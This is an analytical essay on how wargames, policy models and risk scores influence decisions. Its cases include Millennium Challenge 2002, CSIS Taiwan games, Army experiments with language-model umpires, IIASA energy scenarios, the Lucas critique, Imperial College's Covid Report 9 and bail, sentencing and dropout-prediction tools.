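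That account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), reports that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged the damage and counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. Control ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that Control had picked the smallest number of surviving ships that would let Blue continue. A fault in the simulation did prevent Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but when the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the number of ships lost fell by only one, the cruiser *Antietam*.

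Control then restricted Red further, barring it from starting a significant attack during twelve hours of every day. On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders to Red's forces himself, and Control switched off air defences along the route of an airborne landing. Control later had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue couldn't muster enough force to take all four. The director also refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons. Blue had fewer limits. It fired 67 more missile interceptors of one type than would have existed even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

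Control had practical reasons for much of this. Real units were scheduled to land or jump on set dates, and they would have had nothing to do if the Blue fleet had stayed sunk. There were also too few staff to run the simulation around the clock. By Rubel's standard, an umpire may restore ships to keep a freely assessed game going, so long as nobody later cites the outcome as evidence that Blue's methods work.

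The command's analysis plan made that hard to avoid. As Van Riper quotes it, the plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which did not include rejecting it. In its final report, the command called the exercise its "most extensive and realistic assessment" to date, while Van Riper thought that nothing after 29 July tested the concept against an enemy who could win. As the losing commander in the official version, he had an obvious interest in the dispute, but he supports his account with the text of Control's messages.

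The control team clearly skewed the result, partly to keep to the schedule of a command that had already committed itself to the concept. It is much harder to establish whether the exercise then influenced any purchase or war plan.

### CSIS's Taiwan games

The Washington think tank CSIS tried to avoid these problems in its games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a briefing by Cancian, Cancian and colleagues for a House committee, describes a 125-page rulebook for umpires. Dice, tables and computer programs determined the results of combat, and Control could rule only on circumstances that the rules did not cover. To calculate damage from anti-ship missiles, for example, the designers estimated how often missiles fail in flight, how often defences stop them, how often the rest hit a ship, and how much damage each hit does.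 They took the figures from past wars and weapons tests where they could.

They also told the players to pursue their best strategy instead of forecasting what China or the United States would really do. The results therefore describe what could happen if both sides played well, rather than what will happen.

CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports 24 runs of a wargame simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. Repeating the game greatly reduced the effect of unusual dice rolls on the overall results, but it could not correct an error in the rules, which would have affected every run.

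The most widely repeated finding was about ammunition. In the briefing by Cancian and colleagues, American forces used up all 440 of their long-range anti-ship missiles within three to seven days, and Taiwan used up its own anti-ship missiles in a week. Defense Daily quoted a larger figure from CSIS's Seth Jones, who wrote that the United States typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks. The briefing's three-week total is far lower. The most likely reason is that the two versions gave players different stocks, since players in the briefing's version fired all they had of the two main American missiles. The games are therefore better evidence that commanders would use up the best missiles quickly than evidence of how many the United States should buy.

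Other analysts soon based requests on similar results. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick told Congress that in a game run by another think tank, CNAS, the United States had run out of its preferred munitions in the early days of a war, and listed steps for the fiscal 2024 defence bill. CSIS used its games again in 2026, after the United States had fired thousands of missiles in a war with Iran. Its *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* cites the first-week shortages to argue for multiyear contracts. Some defence officials replied that there was no shortage.

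These games reached a very large audience, with more than 1,000 news citations by CSIS's count. Their effect on spending is uncertain. In September 2024 Schneider and Ganz wrote that the United States had not increased its stock of munitions despite the warnings, and by 2026 CSIS credited the Pentagon with a recent ramp-up. But the wars in Ukraine and Iran had also shown how fast modern armies use missiles, and might have led to the same contracts without any wargame. At most, the record shows that the games gave good numbers to one side of a budget argument.

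If Congress buys the missiles, the forecast shortage may never occur, which would make the forecast what Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". CSIS would presumably welcome that outcome, since its 2023 report called for stronger deterrence.

### Language models as umpires and planners

Since 2025, US Army colleges have tried language models in wargames. At the Command and General Staff College, an instructor and two students used one to umpire a staff wargame, in which officers test possible plans before their commander chooses between them. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes how they gave the model Army manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, and told it to judge impartially.

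For the first plan, the officers described every friendly action in detail. The model's rulings consistently favoured the friendly side, and people often had to correct them. For the second plan, the officers ran two copies of the model. They gave one the same kind of detailed description and the other only the main effort and key tasks. They found the rulings from the copy given less detail far more realistic, and concluded that too much detail had stopped the model from using its other information. A long account of one side's actions may also bias the model towards that side. In either case, the outcome of a simulated battle depended on how an officer had worded a request.

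The officers had no independent measure of realism, so they judged a ruling realistic if it matched what they expected. That standard is a problem because Ugaki could have used it to justify his three hits.

In one turn, the model's output changed the staff officers' minds. A friendly battalion with three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five companies. The model calculated that the battalion would keep 75 per cent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 per cent, which the staff thought far too optimistic. The explanation it gave when asked was that the battalion's air support and artillery were fully available. The officers realised that they had been assuming only marginal support. They ran the turn again with weaker support, and the battalion's remaining strength fell to 70, 65 or 55 per cent, depending on what they had weakened.

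The officers took this as proof that the original ruling was sound. Finding the staff's hidden assumption was useful, and the reruns do show that the model's answers move in a sensible direction when the inputs change, but they don't show that 75 was the right number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. A staff that drops its objection after hearing a plausible explanation needs another way to check the figure, such as the result of a comparable real battle.

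*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The team noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into play, and one member still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think this deference delayed the corrections and nearly made the team lose.

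In an exercise earlier that month, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. It also left out Taiwan, which the model had never mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One omission, which the students also made, is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the model, GPT-4o, was old by 2026. One exercise also cannot show that language models lean towards escalation. That would take many runs of the same crisis with different models, and with human teams for comparison. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. Controlled experiments on officers' trust in AI targeting advice are a better guide to how common such deference is.

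### When one model both writes and judges the plan

The War College game exposed the flaw because it was played under constraints that the model did not account for. If the same model had also been the umpire, it might have left out those constraints again and ruled that the plan worked. The staff would then have had seemingly separate reasons for confidence in the plan and in the test, although both depended on the same mistake.

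A wargame usually divides these jobs among people with different goals. Van Riper wanted to beat Blue, and he found weaknesses that Blue's own planners had missed or preferred not to test. The staff college's team recommends using AI to play the enemy because, they say, it has no bias toward the friendly side. But in the team's own first trial, the AI strongly favored the friendly side when officers described that side's actions in detail, as staffs do when they write plans.

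When a model generates the options, the staff never considers the ones it leaves out. Umpires can reject bad plans, but they only rule on plans that someone has proposed.

Unlike human players, a model can replay a wargame with no memory of the last game, so Perla's objection that nobody can replay one doesn't apply. A staff could run a plan a thousand times and see which results were flukes. But those results would show how the model behaves when it plays both sides, and an actual enemy may do something the model never tries. The officers would also miss the experience of playing, which Perla and McGrady consider the main reason wargames work.

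A staff could test for shared errors by having experienced officers umpire one plan written by a model and another written by people, without telling them which was which. Neither college reported such a comparison.

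## Case records from policy simulation

Governments also use computer models to choose policies for whole economies, energy systems and populations. Greenberger, Crenson and Crissey, in *Models in the Policy Process* (1976), studied what officials did with models of city services, national economies and the world. Both the models' builders and their funders thought that governments had used them less than expected, especially in setting policy.

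Warren Walker, one of the analysts on New York's fire project, thought the book's conclusion still held five years later. In a RAND paper also titled *Models in the Policy Process*, Walker (1981) recalls that in most early studies the analyst met the official once to define the problem and again to present the results. By then the problem might have changed, or the official might have forgotten about the project, and the report usually stayed on a shelf. Walker gives impressions rather than a count, but they suggest that famous cases of influential models are exceptions.

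### IIASA's world energy scenarios

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1973 it began a study of the world's energy supply that took seven years and involved more than 140 scientists. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), set out a High and a Low scenario for seven world regions up to 2030. Its main conclusion was that the world had to move towards large solar plants, liquid fuel made from coal, and fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use.

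The published diagram showed three computer models in a loop, one for energy demand, one for supply and one for effects on the economy. Results were supposed to pass around the loop until they agreed. The supply model, MESSAGE, calculated the cheapest mix of energy sources, within limits on how fast each source could grow.

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) shows that he could reproduce their main supply results with a hand calculator. For oil, he took the study's own limits on how much a region could extract in each period. He assumed the region would extract its cheapest oil at the maximum rate until that oil ran out, then start on the next cheapest. For the region that included Western Europe and Japan, his curve matched the published scenario almost exactly.

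For electricity, Keepin took the IIASA study's demand figures and ranked the sources by cost. Hydroelectric power cost $85 per kilowatt-year, conventional nuclear power $136, breeder reactors $143 and coal just over $150. He let each source grow to its limit, starting with the cheapest, until supply met demand. In the High scenario, his results were identical to the model's up to 2010. The journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), concludes that the input data effectively determined several of the main results.

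The projected breeder reactors depended on a small cost difference. In the input data for the same region, cheap uranium ran out around 2005, raising the cost of conventional nuclear power from $136 to $146. That made breeders $3 cheaper, so the model added them as fast as it could. An assumed advantage of 2 per cent, more than twenty years in the future, produced an enormous construction programme. Keepin calculated that breeders would disappear from the Low scenario for Latin America if 8.7 per cent of the region's uranium were cheap instead of 1.6 per cent.

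Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984) that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models. They explained that the team used the models to keep a huge number of assumptions consistent, and never to forecast. The assumptions came from years of earlier research on resources and on how quickly industries can grow. Häfele and Rogner also wrote that a cost-minimising model always switches between options when their costs cross, and that its answer always looks obvious once somebody has found it.

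Häfele and Rogner also found a mistake in Keepin's analysis. He had claimed that nuclear power would vanish from North America's Low scenario by 2030 if it cost 16 per cent more and the region could mine 7 per cent more coal. But his 7 per cent was a total for the fifty years, and by 2030 his version needed almost 40 per cent more coal than the study's limit. When Häfele and Rogner reran the model with an increase of only 7 per cent, nuclear power remained in the scenario, but its average output in 2030 fell from 491 gigawatts to 160. The rerun corrected Keepin's figure but supported his broader argument, since a modest change in a very uncertain cost had removed two-thirds of the nuclear power.

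Checking for consistency is useful because it can reveal, for example, that several regions all plan to import the same coal. But consistent assumptions can still be wrong, as Brian Wynne pointed out in a companion paper to Keepin's.

*Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983) follows what happened to the results after publication. The study had said its scenarios were not predictions, but Häfele drew "robust" conclusions from them in what he called "speech upon speech", and articles in *Science* and *Scientific American* brought them to a wide audience. A member of the US Congress praised the study's "elegant and coherent system solution to a global problem". Several later analyses of energy and climate used the study as their frame of reference.

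When Keepin presented his criticisms, the study's defenders told him that everyone in the field already knew how little the models did. Wynne checked this claim and found that the study's own publications suggested otherwise and that outside experts were surprised. He also quotes Greenberger's observation that people often accepted or rejected a model because of who presented it and what they already believed. In this case, much of the study's persuasiveness probably came from the scale of the project and the apparent sophistication of its models.

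It is less clear that the study changed any government's decisions. Häfele said it had shaped discussions in several governments, but he was not a neutral judge. The world has since built only a handful of large breeder reactors. Schrattenholzer was still writing about the effects of the two critiques in 1992, in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*.

### The Lucas critique

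Keepin objected to untested assumptions. The economist Robert Lucas had already described a problem that affects even a model that fits past data perfectly. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he argues that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. When policy changes, they change their behaviour, and a statistical relation estimated under the old policy may stop holding.

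His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large economic models of the time implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas explained the pattern differently. A business that sees the price of its product rise can't immediately tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up. It is worth producing more only in the first case. Inflation that nobody expected therefore tricks businesses into producing more, while inflation they expected has no such effect. In simplified form,

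output above normal (%) = *b* × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent. In years when inflation turns out to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 per cent, output is 0.5 per cent below normal, normal, 0.5 per cent above and 1 per cent above. An economist who has data on inflation and output, but not on expectations, will find that

output above normal (%) = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

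The economist's equation fits every year perfectly. It also implies that inflation of 6 per cent would raise output by 2 per cent, so the government adopts 6 per cent as its target. The policy may work in the first year. Then businesses come to expect 6 per cent, and the extra output falls to 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, while inflation is three times as high as before. The "−1" in the equation was really −0.5 times expected inflation, and the policy changed it to −3 by raising expectations.

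The value of *b* can change too. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If an erratic policy then triples σ², businesses learn that a rise in their own price probably reflects general inflation, so the fraction falls to a quarter and the same surprise has half the effect.

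In this example, the economist's forecast changes the government's policy, which changes how the businesses behave even if none of them reads the forecast.

A model that forecasts well can still be wrong about the effects of a new policy. Lucas accepted that the big economic models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters achieved this partly by adjusting their equations whenever recent predictions had been too high or too low. Such adjustments keep forecasts close to events, but they don't show what an untried policy would do.

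The error can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Two economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming companies would expect it to last forever. But governments often use such credits as a temporary boost, and a company that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy machinery now. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. By his rough calculation, switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the usual method implied, or somewhat less if companies took time to adjust.

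Lucas's argument doesn't establish how large the error will be in a particular case, and Keynesian economists disputed its importance. They tested whether changes in policy had shifted people's behaviour, and generally blamed other causes for the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Some relations are stable enough to use because they depend very little on what people expect from the government. For example, the speed of a New York fire engine didn't depend on what its driver expected from the city's next budget. Lucas himself thought that people's willingness to shift work and production from one period to another would be fairly stable, and that economists could predict responses to a policy rule that everyone understood.

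Other economists tried to repair the existing models. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes how to rerun them with expectations that respond to the policy, and applies the method to two models used in the Federal Reserve system. This deals with the most obvious fault if people form expectations as the theory assumes.

### Imperial College's Report 9

Epidemic models face a similar difficulty, since people who hear about a dangerous disease tend to avoid each other. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published their ninth report on Covid-19, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The report simulated individual people who could infect each other at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. In the main version,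 each infected person at first infected 2.4 others on average, and 0.9 per cent of those infected died.

The team projected deaths under several responses:

| Response | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None, by the government or by individuals | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households and keep over-70s apart from others for a few months | about 250,000 |
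| Suppression: distancing for everyone, combined with other measures, switched on and off for two years | 8,700 to 98,000 |

Ferguson and colleagues projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States with no response. They called the absence of any response "unlikely" and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even if no government told them to.

On the day the report came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced much stricter measures, and a week later he ordered a lockdown. People involved in the decision said the report had helped change the government's position, according to Medical Brief's *The Imperial College London study that overnight changed UK govt's COVID-19 strategy*. The government said only that it had accelerated its plans because of expert advice.

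The figure of 250,000 was probably more important to ministers than the most striking one, 510,000. The Oman Observer's *Sobering COVID-19 study prompted UK to toughen approach* explained that the lower figure described what might happen under the government's previous plan. Even with the best form of mitigation, patients would need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide.

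British policy was already changing before Report 9 appeared. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), dated 2 March, had estimated the effects of closing schools and isolating the sick. Report 9 says that its results had informed British policy in the weeks before publication. The team had ruled out mitigation only in the last few days before publication, when experience in Italy and Britain led it to double its estimate of the demand for intensive care. Behaviour was changing too, and English football's Premier League had suspended its matches on 13 March without waiting for a government order.

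The government would therefore probably have tightened its measures at some point without Report 9, as hospitals filled up. But the advice could still have prevented a great many infections if it brought the decision forward by a week, because an epidemic that doubles every five days grows to more than two and a half times its size in that time.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

Britain recorded fewer than 100,000 Covid deaths in 2020, far below the model's figure of 510,000. The lockdown, people's own caution and errors in the model could each explain part of the difference, and we can't tell from the number of deaths alone how much each contributed.

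The figure of 510,000 was a conditional projection, an estimate of what would happen *if* nobody responded. A forecast is an estimate of what *will* happen, so a forecaster also has to judge how likely each response is:

forecast = sum over responses of (probability of the response × deaths projected under it).

If a forecaster in early March had given a 5 per cent chance to no response (510,000 deaths), 35 per cent to mitigation (250,000 deaths) and 60 per cent to a form of suppression (40,000 deaths), the forecast would have been 25,500 + 87,500 + 24,000 = 137,000 deaths. An insurance company might find that number useful, but a minister choosing between mitigation and suppression would need the separate projections, because the combined forecast includes a guess about the minister's own choice.

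In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman draws a similar distinction in economics and suggests that economists could forecast better by modelling how governments choose policies. This is awkward for an adviser, because the government's choice may depend on the advice.

Researchers can score a conditional projection if its condition comes true. On 25 March, Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000, given the restrictions then in force and the planned increase in hospital capacity. The restrictions stayed in place, but deaths in British hospitals passed 20,000 a month later, so the estimate was too low. The condition for the projection of 510,000 deaths never came true, so researchers can check only parts of that calculation, for example by comparing the assumed death rate of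 0.9 per cent with later surveys of how many people had been infected.

When people repeat a projection, they easily leave out its assumptions, which are too long to fit in a headline with a figure like "510,000 deaths". After Ferguson's testimony, some commentators treated the estimate of 20,000 deaths as a retraction of the earlier figure, although the two estimates assumed different responses. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) compared one article about the testimony with the news report it cited and found that the report didn't seem to support the article's claim.

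In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues projected that half a million people would die if nobody acted to prevent it. The projection wasn't made false when the warning helped prevent those deaths, though this can make it look like one of Merton's suicidal prophecies. A forecaster who leaves out the condition has the harder, mathematical problem of finding a number that will still be right after people react to it.

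### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

The condition is even easier to overlook when it concerns a technology that might exist in fifty years. Climate-economy models calculate how the world could keep warming below a chosen limit, usually at the lowest cost. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, reviewed hundreds of scenarios from these models. Those likely to keep warming below 2°C typically relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air after 2050, mainly by planting forests and by burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide released. The second method was barely in use outside a few trial projects.

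Late removal appears in model results partly because the models discount future costs. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2080 will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that is about $16 in a model that starts in 2020. If avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2020 costs $50, the model's solution will be to emit now and remove later, provided that its user has allowed removal on that scale. This result is as sensitive to assumed costs and growth limits as IIASA's results for breeder reactors were. Climate researchers use a much-developed version of MESSAGE, among other models.

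In *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) and a longer paper the following year, Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued that the IPCC's scenarios helped to make large-scale carbon dioxide removal seem a normal and legitimate part of climate policy before anyone had shown that it was feasible or publicly discussed whether it was desirable. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C, to try for 1.5°C, and to balance emissions with removals in the second half of the century. The scenarios had shown that such targets were achievable if removal worked on an enormous scale, a condition that politicians leave out when they say that science has shown the targets to be achievable.

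The modellers reply that they explore possible routes and don't recommend any. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC group responsible for the 2014 scenarios, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Paltsev argues in *Energy Scenarios* that modern tools give a good basis for estimating the changes a climate target would require. Without such models, governments would also have had little idea how much carbon removal their delays implied.

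That is a fair defence of the calculations, but policymakers are unlikely to choose an option that the models leave out. In 2018 an IIASA-led team published a scenario that met the 1.5°C target without such removal technologies, by assuming that the world would use far less energy. If modellers had explored that option earlier, policymakers could have considered it sooner.

It is hard to know how much the scenarios changed the targets. Rising seas threatened small island states, which had been campaigning for a 1.5°C limit since before 2010, when modellers had published very few ways to reach it. The scenarios more plausibly affected the timetable, by allowing governments to adopt a strict target without the immediate emissions cuts it would otherwise have required.

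## Measurements of predictive systems in use

Courts, schools and hospitals make thousands of similar decisions every year, and researchers can sometimes compare those made with a prediction to those made without one. They can't do this for a single event like the Paris climate negotiations, which can't be rerun without the climate models. How far to trust such a comparison depends mostly on why some cases came with a prediction and others didn't.

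### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first pay bail. Many courts give the judge a risk assessment, which adds up points for things like age and past convictions to rate the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Kentucky had used such tools inconsistently since the 1970s. In 2011 it made them mandatory and set a default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without a money bond, though judges could still decide otherwise.

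The median judge overruled the default for about two-thirds of the defendants it covered. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the law.

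The Intercept (2020) gives a larger figure from Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which used records of more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. Both figures can be right, because waiving bail for defendants who would have paid it changes the judge's order but not the number of people in jail. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this rise had disappeared too.

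The law took effect statewide all at once, so Stevenson had to rely mainly on comparing outcomes before and after it. A sudden jump right after the change is fairly good evidence that the law caused it. The slow decline is harder to interpret, since crime, jail crowding and the judges themselves could all have changed over five years. Stevenson's explanation was that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

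Judges also had a reason to be cautious about releasing defendants. Kentucky's circuit judges run for election, and voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a harmless one who stayed in jail. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that those judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased the pressures on them. If judges ignore scores that favour release and cite scores that favour detention, the scores would still affect decisions, but not in the way reformers wanted.

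### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in July 2002. Its legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison or jail, and the score was supposed to identify the quarter least likely to reoffend. If a person convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence scored below a cutoff, the judge received a form with a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment.

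Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect of the recommendation with a regression discontinuity design, comparing people just below the cutoff with people just above it. Because a one-point difference in score means little, the two groups should be nearly identical except for the recommendation. People who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

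The same economists then compared eligible offenders with offenders whom the policy did not affect, before and after 2002, and this time found no change in the overall incarceration rate or in average sentences. The two results are compatible because judges had become more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. A state official who looked only at the totals would have missed that the score had changed who went to prison.

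Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reshuffling reduced crime, as it should have if the score had helped judges pick out the most dangerous offenders. Part of the reason is that the judges' goals differed from the one the score was designed for. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises a defendant's score, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the incarceration rate of young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older ones, but it rose by 4. An analyst who counts every departure from the score as a judge's mistake will therefore overestimate how much crime the score could prevent.

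Virginia's separate score for sex offenders permitted longer sentences for high scorers but no new leniency for low scorers, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime. They didn't test this explanation directly, but several judges told them they worried about such blame.

Judges also appeared to use the nonviolent score less over the years. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), again reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

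### A randomised trial in Dane County

The best evidence from courts comes from a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Kosuke Imai and colleagues. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment for a given case. This instrument uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

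*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared 943 cases decided without the score with 948 decided with it. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5 per cent when they had. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

As in Virginia, the effect is not visible in the totals. Judges demanded cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases with or without the score. But when the formula recommended cash bail, they demanded it in 43 per cent of cases without the score and 52 per cent with it. When the formula recommended release without payment, they demanded cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without the score and 11 per cent with it.

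It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. If a judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael and colleagues solved part of this problem by counting two kinds of mistake: releasing a person who then misbehaves, and demanding bail from a person who would have behaved. For each group of cases,

mistakes = (released and misbehaved) + (would behave if released) − (released and behaved).

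The first and last quantities are in the court records. The middle one is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. They found no significant difference in mistakes between the groups. On the same measure, judges who overruled the formula were right to do so on average. Following it in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, mostly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved without it.

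The measure treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which a crime victim or a wrongly jailed defendant might dispute. The trial may also understate the score's effect, because judges who saw scores in some cases could have learned which facts raised them and applied that knowledge in the cases without scores, making the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' responsiveness to scores could bias the results of such trials. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial in Utah that recorded all the information each judge had, which should make it easier to model how judges weigh a score against everything else.

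### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The Dane County judges received correctly calculated scores, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong ones, which let researchers study how people respond to them. Since 2016, workers there who answer calls about possible child abuse have received a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children will later be removed from their home. They use the score, the caller's account and the family's records to decide whether to open an investigation.

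*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a tool that shows risk scores to workers screening calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For a time, the tool calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. The study recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers had changed their behaviour after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

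That result is encouraging for anyone worried about automation bias, but the workers could look up much of the information that the system had got wrong. An experienced worker would find a very low score odd for a family with several earlier investigations. An official who receives only the score can't make that check. A fault that affects every case slightly would also be harder to spot than one that badly distorts a few.

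### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools use predictions to decide which pupils get extra help. From 2012, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to predict whether they would finish high school on time. It labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk and put the labels on a website that schools could consult. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using data on about 215,000 pupils whose graduation outcomes were known.

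The system ranked pupils well. About 97 per cent of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent at high risk. Its estimates of each pupil's chance of graduating were less accurate. They were consistently too low, and by different amounts for different groups. Among pupils whose true chance was 80 per cent, the system predicted about 35 per cent for White pupils and about 60 per cent for non-White pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped these White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to graduate.

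Schools are meant to respond to a high-risk label with tutoring or counselling, which should make the prediction less likely to come true. Perdomo and colleagues tested this with the same design as the Virginia study, comparing pupils on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A moderate-risk label, compared with a low-risk one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

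The study leaves open whether the warnings failed, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they did. A gain of 5 points would be worth having, since it is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate is imprecise because only 1,888 of the 215,000 pupils were close enough to the line to count. It also doesn't cover pupils far below the line, who might have gained more or less from the same help.

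Earlier trials give little reason to expect a large effect. The US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use a warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Wisconsin's education department told schools which pupils to look at first but didn't prescribe how to help them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what the schools did, so researchers can't tell whether the help was ineffective or pupils never received it.

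Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Once the researchers knew a pupil's school and district, the pupil's test scores, race and other personal details improved the prediction only slightly. They argue that the state could have chosen pupils for help just as effectively from facts about their schools. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The argument depends on Wisconsin's unusually sharp divisions between districts, and the researchers caution against applying it to a place like New York City.

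### Patrols and the records they create

A school can learn after four years which students graduated, regardless of what it predicted. A police department has no such independent check for many crimes, because its records depend partly on where it sends patrols. Similarly, Fybish and Susnjak note that a lender may have repayment data only for the loans it approved.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published predictive-policing algorithm to police-recorded drug crimes in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and found it spread widely across the city, whereas recorded drug crimes were concentrated in a few mostly non-White, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime there by 20 per cent, the algorithm's confidence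 that crime was concentrated in those areas rose steadily.

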